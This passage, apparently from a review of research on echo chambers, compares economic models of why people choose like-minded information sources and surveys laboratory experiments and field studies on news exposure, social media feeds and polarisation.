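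This theory explains why groups are closed, but not why their members are like-minded. Nora cares about how well she knows Omar's perspective, not how far it is from hers. The theory produces echo chambers in the usual sense if people better understand those who resemble them, which seems plausible but is an additional assumption. It also suggests an unusual remedy, which is to publish forecasters' track records. This would make unfamiliar forecasters easier to interpret, and could reopen a group without persuading anyone to be more open-minded.

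### Agreement as a sign of quality

People may also be unsure who is well informed. In *Mutual Admiration Clubs*, some people receive real evidence while others receive pure noise that they mistake for evidence. Each person wants to join the group with the most real information, but has to use their own prior to judge which group that is.

For instance, suppose someone who is 80 percent sure that an old bridge is safe meets two engineers. Half of all engineers have run a test that is right 90 percent of the time, and the other half have run one that is no better than a coin toss. Given this person's prior, an engineer who says the bridge is safe is 60 percent likely to have run the good test, while one who says it isn't is only 34 percent likely. This person is right to prefer the engineer who agrees, though someone who started out 80 percent sure that the bridge was unsafe would be right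 to prefer the other.

*Echo Chambers: Social Learning under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Cole Williams, 2023) models people who doubt whether others' opinions are relevant to them. They can't see one another's preferences or priors, so an unusual opinion might reflect either new information or different taste. Williams finds that people rationally give more weight to opinions close to their own, which he calls "local learning". When they can choose whom to learn from, local learning leads to echo chambers.

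Suppose a traveller is reading hotel reviews, and half of all reviewers share the traveller's taste. Reviewers who share it give a rating within one star of the traveller's own first impression 80 percent of the time, and the others do so 30 percent of the time. A reviewer whose rating is that close is 73 percent likely to share the traveller's taste, compared with 22 percent for one whose rating is further away. The traveller should therefore pay more attention to the closer review, even if they don't enjoy agreement or want to avoid bad news.

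These two explanations and the attention game make different predictions about how people respond to surprising opinions. A player in the game treats an objection from the own-biased source as proof and immediately changes their decision. The traveller discounts a surprising review because it probably comes from someone with different taste. An experiment that varied how much people knew about each other's tastes could distinguish between the explanations. If Williams is right, people should become more willing to hear opinions far from their own once they know that the speaker wants the same things.

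### Honest talk among people with similar aims

Players in the attention game share news automatically and have no reason to lie. Jann and Schottmuller study people who care about one another's decisions and so may want to mislead. In their model, each person chooses a room and hears what the others in it say, but can't check whether it is true. In a supplement, they work out the case of two groups with different aims.

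Suppose ten councillors each recommend how much to spend on flood defences. The right amount depends on ten facts, each of which adds either nothing or 1 million. Each councillor has evidence about one fact, and that evidence is right 70 percent of the time. Five councillors want to spend the right amount, and the other five want to spend *b* million more. All of them also want their colleagues' recommendations to be close to their own ideal.

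Councillors who want to spend more are tempted to say that their fact adds to the bill even if their evidence suggests otherwise. They report honestly only if the average gap between their aim and their listeners' aims is at most *p* − 1/2, the limit given in the supplement, where *p* is the chance that the evidence is right. Here the limit is 0.2. A councillor in a room with all the others has nine listeners, five of whom have a different aim, so the average gap is 5*b*/9. Everyone is therefore honest if *b* is at most 0.36.

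When *b* is 0.3, councillors in one large room each learn all ten pieces of evidence. When *b* is 0.4, nobody in that room can believe anything they hear, so each councillor has only one piece. If the two groups separate, everyone becomes honest and each councillor has five. Segregation improves everybody's information in this case, but a modest narrowing of their aims would improve it much more. Better evidence would too, because a higher *p* makes people willing to speak honestly to listeners who differ more from them.

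As in the attention game, councillors in separate rooms are tempted to switch. A councillor who moves to the other room can hear five honest people instead of four. Nobody there will believe the newcomer, but they will still be honest with each other. The newcomer gains one piece of evidence, while each of the four former companions loses one. At a *b* of 0.4, the councillor stays only if each colleague's decision matters to them at least a quarter as much as their own. Concern for those colleagues' decisions therefore keeps people from switching, whereas in the attention game the advantage of the default does.

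Partial separation can leave people better informed on average than either complete mixing or complete separation. Suppose one group has six members, the other has four, and *b* is 0.31. In a single room, the four would lie because too many of their listeners have different aims. Moving one member of the larger group out of the room makes the other nine honest. The ten councillors then have an average of 8.2 pieces of evidence, compared with 6.4 in a single room and 5.2 if the groups separate completely. However, the person outside has only one piece and may well want to come back.

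With two equal groups, Jann and Schottmuller find that the best arrangement is always either a single room where everyone is honest or full segregation. When people don't reach the best arrangement on their own, the best equilibrium has too little segregation. Uncertainty about others' preferences makes segregation more valuable. This is a much stronger defence of echo chambers than the one in the attention game, where separation does only slightly better than a merged source. But it applies only where people have a stake in what others decide and can't verify what they hear.

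### Choosing partners when people design what they reveal

In Jann and Schottmuller's model, people can say anything. *Learning from like-minded people* (Meng, 2021) uses Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. The receiver knows the rule, so the sender can't lie outright but can choose which information the receiver gets.

Such a rule can make a truthful adviser useless. Suppose a listener thinks a plan has a 30 percent chance of working and will adopt it if that chance reaches 50 percent. An adviser who always wants the plan adopted can promise to recommend it whenever it will work, and also in three sevenths of the cases where it won't. The adviser then recommends the plan 60 percent of the time, and half of those recommendations are right, just enough to persuade the listener. But the listener still makes the wrong decision 30 percent of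 the time, as often as with no advice. An adviser who shared the listener's aims would have revealed whether the plan would work.

People in Meng's model have different priors. They first form coalitions of communication partners, then each receives a private signal and sends a message to their partner. They want both to learn and to influence what others do, but the best partners for learning are not the best for influence. Like-minded people reveal more, but there is little point in influencing them because they would act in much the same way anyway. With only two possible signals and two possible actions, Meng finds that the wish to learn outweighs the wish to influence, so people pair up with those who think alike, even though this is inefficient for society.

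This result contrasts with Jann and Schottmuller's finding that people may segregate too little. Both models depend on strategic communication, so distrust of the other side does not by itself determine whether separation is harmful. That also depends on whether people can commit to what they will reveal and whether they meet in pairs or in rooms.

### The models side by side

The models differ in what prevents people from learning from everyone, and so in what would change the outcome. The models in the first four rows have no echo chambers, so for them the last column shows what would correct a shared mistake or a failure to learn.

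| Model | What is scarce | Who chooses the links | Do views converge? | What would open the chamber or correct the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | Others' evidence, since people see only choices | Nobody; everyone sees all earlier choices | On one action, which may be wrong | New public evidence, or stronger private evidence |
| Acemoglu, Dahleh, Lobel and Ozdaglar | Sight of earlier choices | Nobody; the network is given | On the truth, if private beliefs are unbounded and observations expand | Links to more recent choosers |
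| *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation* | The number of people each person can observe | Each person | On the truth, if observing is free and private beliefs are unbounded | Stronger private evidence |
| Repeated exchange | Others' evidence, at first | Nobody; the network is given | Usually, though agreed actions may be wrong | Private evidence that varies smoothly or can be very strong |
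| Sethi and Yildiz | Knowledge of others' perspectives | Each person, in every period | Not fully, because perspectives still differ | Better initial knowledge of perspectives |
| *Mutual Admiration Clubs* | Knowledge of who is informed | Each person, by joining a group | Not necessarily between groups | Independent evidence of competence |
| Williams | Knowledge of others' preferences or priors | Each person | Mostly among people who already agree | Knowing what others want or believed at the start |
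| Jann and Schottmuller | Honest communication | Each person, by choosing a room | Within honest rooms | Closer aims, or more accurate evidence |
| Meng | Partners who reveal what they know | People forming coalitions | Not necessarily between coalitions | Different incentives for choosing partners |
| Attention game | Attention | Each player | No; silence moves the two sides apart | Decisions that others see in time, or highly visible players on the other side, unless preferences are strong |

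## What experiments and field studies show

Hu and colleagues predict that if scarce attention divides people into echo chambers, the beliefs of a majority should move toward their default, while those of a minority should move sharply away from it. Their formulas also give the size of each group and how confident its members should be, which makes the theory easier to test and reject.

### The beliefs the game predicts

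Imagine many separate societies with two players on each side, all with a bandwidth and a visibility of 2 and preferences strong enough to sustain echo chambers. Each player has an 11.6 percent chance of missing a message that the own-biased source sends, so the players should end up as follows:

| | If the default is right | If the default is wrong | Both states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who hear nothing | 100% | 11.6% | 55.8% |
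| Players who receive the message | 0% | 88.4% | 44.2% |
| Average belief in the default | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.5 |

As in the earlier examples, players who hear nothing become about 90 percent sure of their default, but each side's average belief across both states stays at one half.

If spoon-feeding is in fact better, every parent who prefers it will be about 90 percent sure that it is. Of the parents who prefer baby-led weaning, about 88 percent will have learned the truth, and the other 12 percent will be about 90 percent sure that baby-led weaning is better. The average belief in spoon-feeding is then 89.6 percent in both groups. A survey that compared the two averages would find no gap, because the only parents who are wrong are the few who missed the news.

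The reversals are a minority in the society as a whole, but they all happen on one side, where they are the large majority. So on any single question, people should convert in only one direction.

Confidence and conversion also have to rise together. About 89 percent of the mistaken side must have changed their minds for silence to leave people 90 percent sure. If only 10 percent had, the disruption probability would be 0.9, and silence would leave everyone else less than 53 percent sure. If β represents people's initial beliefs, they can be more confident than this, but only because they started out confident. At a β of 0.1, the same silence raises their belief only from 90.9 to 91.7 percent.

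Two confident political camps that rarely lose a member don't fit this pattern very well. Political questions seldom produce anything like proof, which could explain why few people leave. But it would make their confidence harder to explain, because a source's silence is a reason to become more confident only if the source could have proved the default wrong.

Researchers have mostly tested separate steps of the argument. Testing the full pattern would require measuring the same people's beliefs repeatedly, on questions with known answers. If the theory is right, people choose friendly sources because those sources can surprise them, so their choice should depend on what they stand to lose. Surprising news should also change an audience's beliefs more than predictable news does. Within a group, the few members with the most time should do most of the first-hand reading.

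Even if people do choose sources that share their views, limited attention may not be the reason. They may enjoy agreement or trust people who agree with them, or a platform's algorithm may be choosing for them.

### Choosing between biased sources in the laboratory

In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) tested whether people can identify the more useful of two biased sources. The 344 participants, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn containing known numbers of green and orange balls. Before guessing, they chose one of two computerised advisers, whose error rates they could see. They earned $10 if their guess in a randomly chosen round was correct.

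In some rounds, the advisers could give false reports. The green-biased adviser always said "green" when the ball was green, and said "orange" 70 percent of the time when it was orange. A report of "orange" therefore proved that the ball was orange, while "green" was only weak evidence that it was green. This adviser is equivalent to the primary source in the attention game with a disruption probability of 0.3, except that it says "green" where the source would be silent. Someone who is initially 70 percent sure of green will guess wrong 9 percent of the time with the green-biased adviser and 21 percent of the time with the orange-biased one.

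In other rounds, the advisers never lied but sometimes failed to report. The green-biased adviser revealed a green ball 70 percent of the time and an orange ball 30 percent of the time, and the orange-biased adviser did the reverse. The same person should now consult the orange-biased adviser, who is more likely to supply proof that green is wrong. The error rate is 9 percent with the orange-biased adviser and 21 percent with the green-biased one, the reverse of the previous case.

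Anyone who simply likes friendly advisers will choose well in rounds where advisers can be wrong, and badly in rounds where they can stay silent but can't be wrong. Participants chose the better adviser 64 percent of the time in the first kind of round and 52 percent in the second. In simpler control rounds, where one adviser was plainly more informative, they chose correctly 89 percent of the time, so most of them had understood the instructions.

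Charness and colleagues estimate that about four fifths of participants followed a recognisable rule. Of these, 37 percent chose the more useful adviser in both kinds of round, 34 percent always chose the friendly one, 17 percent always chose the opposing one, and 12 percent chose whichever was more likely to reveal the answer with certainty.

This evidence partly supports the attention game. Its players behave like the 37 percent. In the rounds that match the game, the 34 percent behave the same way but for a different reason, and they would keep choosing the friendly source after it stopped being useful.

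The experiment largely rules out the usual explanations for that second group. Participants had no reason to care whether a ball was green, and the contents of the urn changed too often for them to grow attached to a belief. They also knew exactly how reliable each adviser was, so trust played no part. In a questionnaire, many defended their rule with thoughtful but mistaken arguments about probability, and those who did worse on reasoning tests were more likely to use a poor rule. So some people may seek out friendly sources because they misjudge which source is more informative.

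Participants erred more in choosing advisers than in understanding them. In half of the sessions, participants also had to use advisers they had not chosen. Those who always picked the friendly adviser achieved 41 percent of the possible improvement in accuracy. Charness and colleagues calculate that they would have achieved 77 percent if they had picked the better adviser each time.

A related online experiment with 201 Americans suggests that a source's reputation can outweigh a person's existing beliefs (Montanari and Nunnari, 2023). When one source was more reliable than the other, participants tended to consult it even if it was less useful to them. When the two sources were equally reliable, participants chose the friendly one about two thirds of the time. That share fell to 24 percent when the friendly source gave false reports 70 percent of the time and the opposing source did so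 30 percent of the time.

Choosing the opposing source made sense for participants who were 60 percent sure of their initial view, because it reduced their chance of a mistake from 28 percent with the friendly source to 18 percent. But participants who were 80 percent sure also chose the opposing source, which could not help them. Even if it had contradicted their first guess, they would still have thought that guess was probably right. They would therefore have been wrong 20 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent using the friendly source. Players in the attention game also choose an opposing source if it is good enough, but those with strong preferences need a much better one to switch.

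### Changing what people stand to lose

A better way to separate inattention from confirmation bias is to keep people's beliefs fixed and change what is at stake. Novák, Matveenko and Ravaioli (2023) did this in *The Status Quo and Belief Polarization of Inattentive Agents*, with 85 volunteers at Columbia University. Each volunteer chose between a safe option worth a known number of points and a box containing a red, yellow or blue ball, worth 10, 50 or 80 points respectively. The three colours were equally likely, and more points gave a better chance of winning $15. Before choosing, the volunteer could consult one of two advisers.

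When the safe option was worth 30 points, the volunteer needed to know only whether the ball was red, and when it was worth 65, only whether it was blue. Suppose the ball was yellow and each question got a correct answer. Learning that the ball wasn't red would raise a person's estimate of the box from 47 points to 65, while learning that it wasn't blue would lower it to 30. Two people who started with the same belief and heard only the truth would move in opposite directions because they had asked different questions.

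The real advisers were imperfect, but the volunteers responded to the stakes. In the 11 pairs of rounds where a perfectly rational person would switch advisers, they chose the adviser best suited to the lower safe option 66 percent of the time when the safe option was low and 30 percent of the time when it was high. Someone who only wanted to confirm a belief would have consulted the same adviser in both cases, because the odds never changed. This is the clearest evidence that people choose sources partly to help them make a decision.

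The resulting polarisation was only 32 percent as large as the model predicted. In a later summary, Novák and colleagues report that participants switched advisers 72 percent as often as they should have and revised their beliefs 87 percent as far as they should have. Most of the shortfall arose because participants preferred advisers who were simple or could offer certainty, even when a more complicated adviser would have been more useful.

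The result carries over only partly to echo chambers. The volunteers' average estimates diverged because a yellow ball was neither the best nor the worst outcome. With only two states there is no middle outcome, so this kind of polarisation can't occur. This is consistent with the equal averages in the parenting example. The volunteers also had no one to listen to except the advisers.

People reading real news can have the motives that these laboratory experiments removed. Chopra and colleagues told some Americans that an outlet was biased to the left or to the right, then measured demand for a newsletter covering its articles. People wanted the newsletter less only if the bias went against their own politics. The researchers take this as a sign that people trade accuracy against confirmation. But a player in the attention game would also avoid an outlet with the opposite bias, so this pattern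 alone doesn't show which motive people had. The researchers would also need to know whether readers expected an outlet biased toward their own side to report when that side was wrong.

### Surprising endorsements

Knight and Chiang found that surprising newspaper endorsements persuade more readers than predictable ones. This is the best field evidence that audiences take a source's bias into account. Their data cover 32,014 people, about 12 percent of whom answered the survey after their newspaper had endorsed a candidate.

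Knight and Chiang also tested whether an endorsement has any effect beyond its surprise value. If readers took endorsements at face value, even a predictable one would win some votes. Once Knight and Chiang accounted for surprise, they found no sign of this. Their estimates suggest that a newspaper can't help a party simply by always supporting it.

Readers of partisan papers may have changed their minds less often because they were more partisan themselves. To check, Knight and Chiang looked only at people who called themselves moderates, and the effect of surprise was larger among them than in the full sample. The result weakened when they allowed each newspaper's readers to follow their own trend over the campaign.

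This evidence supports the way players in the game interpret messages, but does little to explain why they choose their sources. It also doesn't show whether sharp reversals occur, because the survey questioned different people each day. A 3 percent shift toward a candidate could mean that a few readers changed their minds completely, or that a larger number were already wavering and moved slightly. Trust could produce the same pattern if readers have more faith in a newspaper that sometimes criticises its own side.

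Hu and colleagues also cite Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan's study of the spread of Fox News across American towns between 1996 and 2000. Access to the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, which implies that it persuaded 11.6 percent of the non-Republicans in its audience. A biased source can persuade rational viewers, because it can change how they vote without changing their average belief. But viewers who failed to allow for the channel's bias would also have moved toward the Republicans, so the result is weak evidence that viewers were rational.

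### What people see online

The simplest field studies record what people read. In a 2016 paper, Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao analysed the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. People's reading was more ideologically divided when they reached articles through social networks and search engines than when they reached them directly. But the same channels exposed people to more material from the side they liked less. Most online reading still consisted of visits to the home pages of favourite, usually mainstream, outlets.

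The attention game predicts loyalty to a favourite home page, but habit, trust or a taste for agreement could also produce it, and browsing histories can't separate these explanations. The extra exposure to the other side fits the game less well, since its players would give such material no attention.

Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, went further by changing what people saw. In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users and randomly assigned them to be offered subscriptions to four liberal outlets, four conservative outlets, or none. The subscriptions were free and already available to anyone, and Levy didn't pay participants to accept. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one.

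Levy tracked the browsing of 1,835 participants. People offered outlets from the other side visited those outlets' websites 3.04 times on average in the two weeks after the offer, compared with 1.70 times for people without an offer. They also shared more of the outlets' posts, and not only to criticise them. The effect on their overall mix of news shrank over the following weeks but was still detectable after 12 weeks.

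If these users had already divided their attention in the best possible way, an offer of something freely available should have changed little. The offer may have made the opposing outlets more visible, in the game's sense, by placing their posts in front of people. But a player who finds the opposing source more useful moves all their attention from the own-biased source to it, whereas Levy's participants added a few visits and otherwise kept reading much the same news. Levy concludes that people often read whatever news reaches them, which directly challenges a model in which players plan all their attention in advance. The result doesn't favour confirmation bias either, since people who disliked opposing views would have declined the offer or ignored the posts.

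In Levy's data, Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from outlets they had newly subscribed to when those outlets leaned against their own politics. Some of what looks like selective attention by users therefore results from what the algorithm shows them. But the algorithm may have been responding to each user's earlier clicks, so its effect is hard to separate completely from users' own choices.

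### Does exposure change opinions?

About two months after the offer, 17,635 of Levy's participants answered a second survey. The new subscriptions had no detectable effect on their political opinions, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a shift larger than about 0.8 percent of the gap between liberals and conservatives. Levy also found no sign that some people had been persuaded while others moved the opposite way.

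Feelings toward the other party did change slightly. Levy asked people to rate each party from 0 to 100 and compared those offered subscriptions from the opposing side with those offered subscriptions from their own. An offer from the opposing side narrowed the gap between the two ratings by 0.58 points, and subscribing narrowed it by 0.96. For comparison, the gap in the United States had widened by 4 to 11 points over 20 years, depending on the survey sample.

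The attention game does not model dislike of the other party, which political scientists call affective polarisation, because its players disagree about a fact and have no feelings about each other. The lack of any effect on opinions is more relevant to the game. The participants may have seen no proof, or their opinions may have depended on values that no news story could refute.

In an earlier experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, exposure to opposing views on Twitter instead pushed people further from the other side. Levy suggests two reasons for the difference. Bail's participants saw messages from opinion leaders rather than news outlets, and they were paid to keep following them, so the group included people who would normally have avoided such messages. This kind of backlash can't happen in the game, because a message against the default is proof and everyone accepts it.

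Other researchers have reduced like-minded content instead of adding opposing content. During the 2020 presidential election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta to cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users. Those users saw more from the other side, but the researchers found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims.

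If attention to a feed worked as it does in the game, a cut of this size should affect how sure a reader is about a new question. A lone reader with a bandwidth of 2 is 88 percent sure of the default after hearing nothing. If a third of that attention yielded nothing, the reader would be only 79 percent sure. But political attitudes are rarely new, and users could have made up for the cut elsewhere. The result counts against the idea that a like-minded feed keeps people polarised from week to week, but it can't show why they chose like-minded sources in the first place.

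Leaving the platform altogether has a larger effect. Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The participants' views on political issues became less polarised, but they also knew less about the news. Levy reports that the gap between participants' ratings of the two parties narrowed by 2.09 points, although this change was not statistically significant.

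The attention game predicts changes in the same directions. A player who loses a friend's help becomes more likely to miss the news and has less reason to treat silence as evidence. In the society with two players on each side, losing the other member of the chamber would lower a player's confidence after silence from 89.6 to 88.1 percent. But deactivating Facebook removes friends, outlets and the algorithm at once, so almost any theory in which people get political news there would predict something similar.

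### When the friendly source leaves things out

A television study offers stronger evidence that opposing news can change minds. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla studied regular Fox News viewers and paid some of them to watch CNN for a month. The paid viewers learned new things, and their attitudes became more moderate, at least on the issues CNN covered.

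This outcome fits poorly with the strongest form of confirmation bias, since committed viewers accepted information from a channel they would normally have avoided. It also fits poorly with the attention game. If Fox reported everything that could show its viewers they were wrong, they would have had little to learn from CNN. If Fox left such things out, its viewers were like participants in the second kind of round in Santa Barbara, and would have done better to consult the opposing source. They may have avoided CNN because they did not know what Fox omitted, or because they preferred not to know.

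The reason viewers don't normally watch CNN matters for policy. People who don't realise that a source leaves things out could benefit from being told, but people who distrust CNN would need some reason to believe it. The experiment can't show which explanation applies, because the payments got viewers to watch in either case.

### Feeds since 2023

More recent experiments have focused on how platforms rank what people see. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser tool moved up or down any posts in each person's feed that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount.

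That is more than twice the effect of subscribing to opposing outlets in Levy's study, although the two experiments made different comparisons. The difference suggests that the tone of political content may affect hostility at least as much as its source. The attention game leaves out tone, because a message matters in the game only if it arrives.

In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to the platform's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved toward more conservative positions on several current issues. Switching it off had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

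This could help explain why changes to a feed sometimes appear to have no effect. The algorithm may already have shaped the list of accounts a person follows before researchers intervene. That influence also makes it harder to treat the list as evidence of rational choice. In the game, players know all the available sources and choose among them, but these users seem to have kept sources that the platform first chose for them.

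### Evidence of sharp reversals

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that studies of social media seldom look for polarisation and reversal in the same people, but they cite two studies of Twitter as evidence that reversals happen. One, on the debate over the impeachment of Brazil's president in 2016, found that opposing content from people's closest contacts made beliefs less uniform within each ideological group. In the other, Pablo Barberá found that most users saw opposing views through acquaintances, and that this moderated their politics.

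Neither closely matches the prediction. A player who reverses goes from 90 percent confidence to certainty of the opposite, rather than becoming more moderate. The news should also come from the player's own side, but these users heard it from people who disagreed with them. Barberá's acquaintances look more like the brokers that the game omits.

The evidence that reading concentrates in a few people is equally indirect. Hu and colleagues cite research on "news junkies", a small group who still spend a lot of time on serious news while most people spend little. Under the theory, such people should attract more attention, and their friends should then read less. This difference in reading doesn't establish either step, since the others may be less interested in news.

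### Testing the whole game

None of these experiments tests Hu and colleagues' game. The laboratory participants chose among advisers rather than one another. The social media users could listen to friends, but researchers could not see how much attention they had, what they stood to lose or whether the news they received was true.

Hu and colleagues propose a controlled experiment that would track how people divide their attention, how their beliefs change and what they then do. Researchers could vary how much attention is available, how visible each participant is and how large the group is, and compare the results with the equilibrium.

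A version of the experiment based on the formulas could also separate inattention from confirmation bias. Experimenters would put people in groups of four, with two who prefer each answer, a bandwidth of 0.8 and a visibility of 10. They would charge $10 for wrongly choosing the alternative and vary only the charge for wrongly choosing the default. If that charge is $3 (β = 0.3), echo chambers are the only pure equilibrium. If it is $9, the only pure equilibrium is one-sided attention, with all four people following one source. Raising the charge from $3 to $9 should therefore reduce the share of people following their friendly source from all to half. People who always match their source to their preferred answer would not respond to the change.

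The incentives would be modest. Starting from echo chambers, a participant who crossed over would lose 74 cents on average in the $3 version and gain 26 cents in the $9 version. In Santa Barbara, choosing the wrong adviser lowered a participant's expected winnings by as much as $1.50, but people still made many mistakes. With the bandwidth and visibility of 2 used in most of the earlier examples, the gain from crossing over at a β of 0.9 would be less than 3 cents, which few participants would notice.

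Participants would also need many rounds to learn whether the others were reading, since listening to someone is worthwhile only if that person has been reading. The researchers should therefore record what participants believe about one another's reading as well as where they direct their own attention. If people stayed in separate camps in the $9 version, those records would help the researchers tell whether they liked agreement or hadn't noticed that the other side was better informed.
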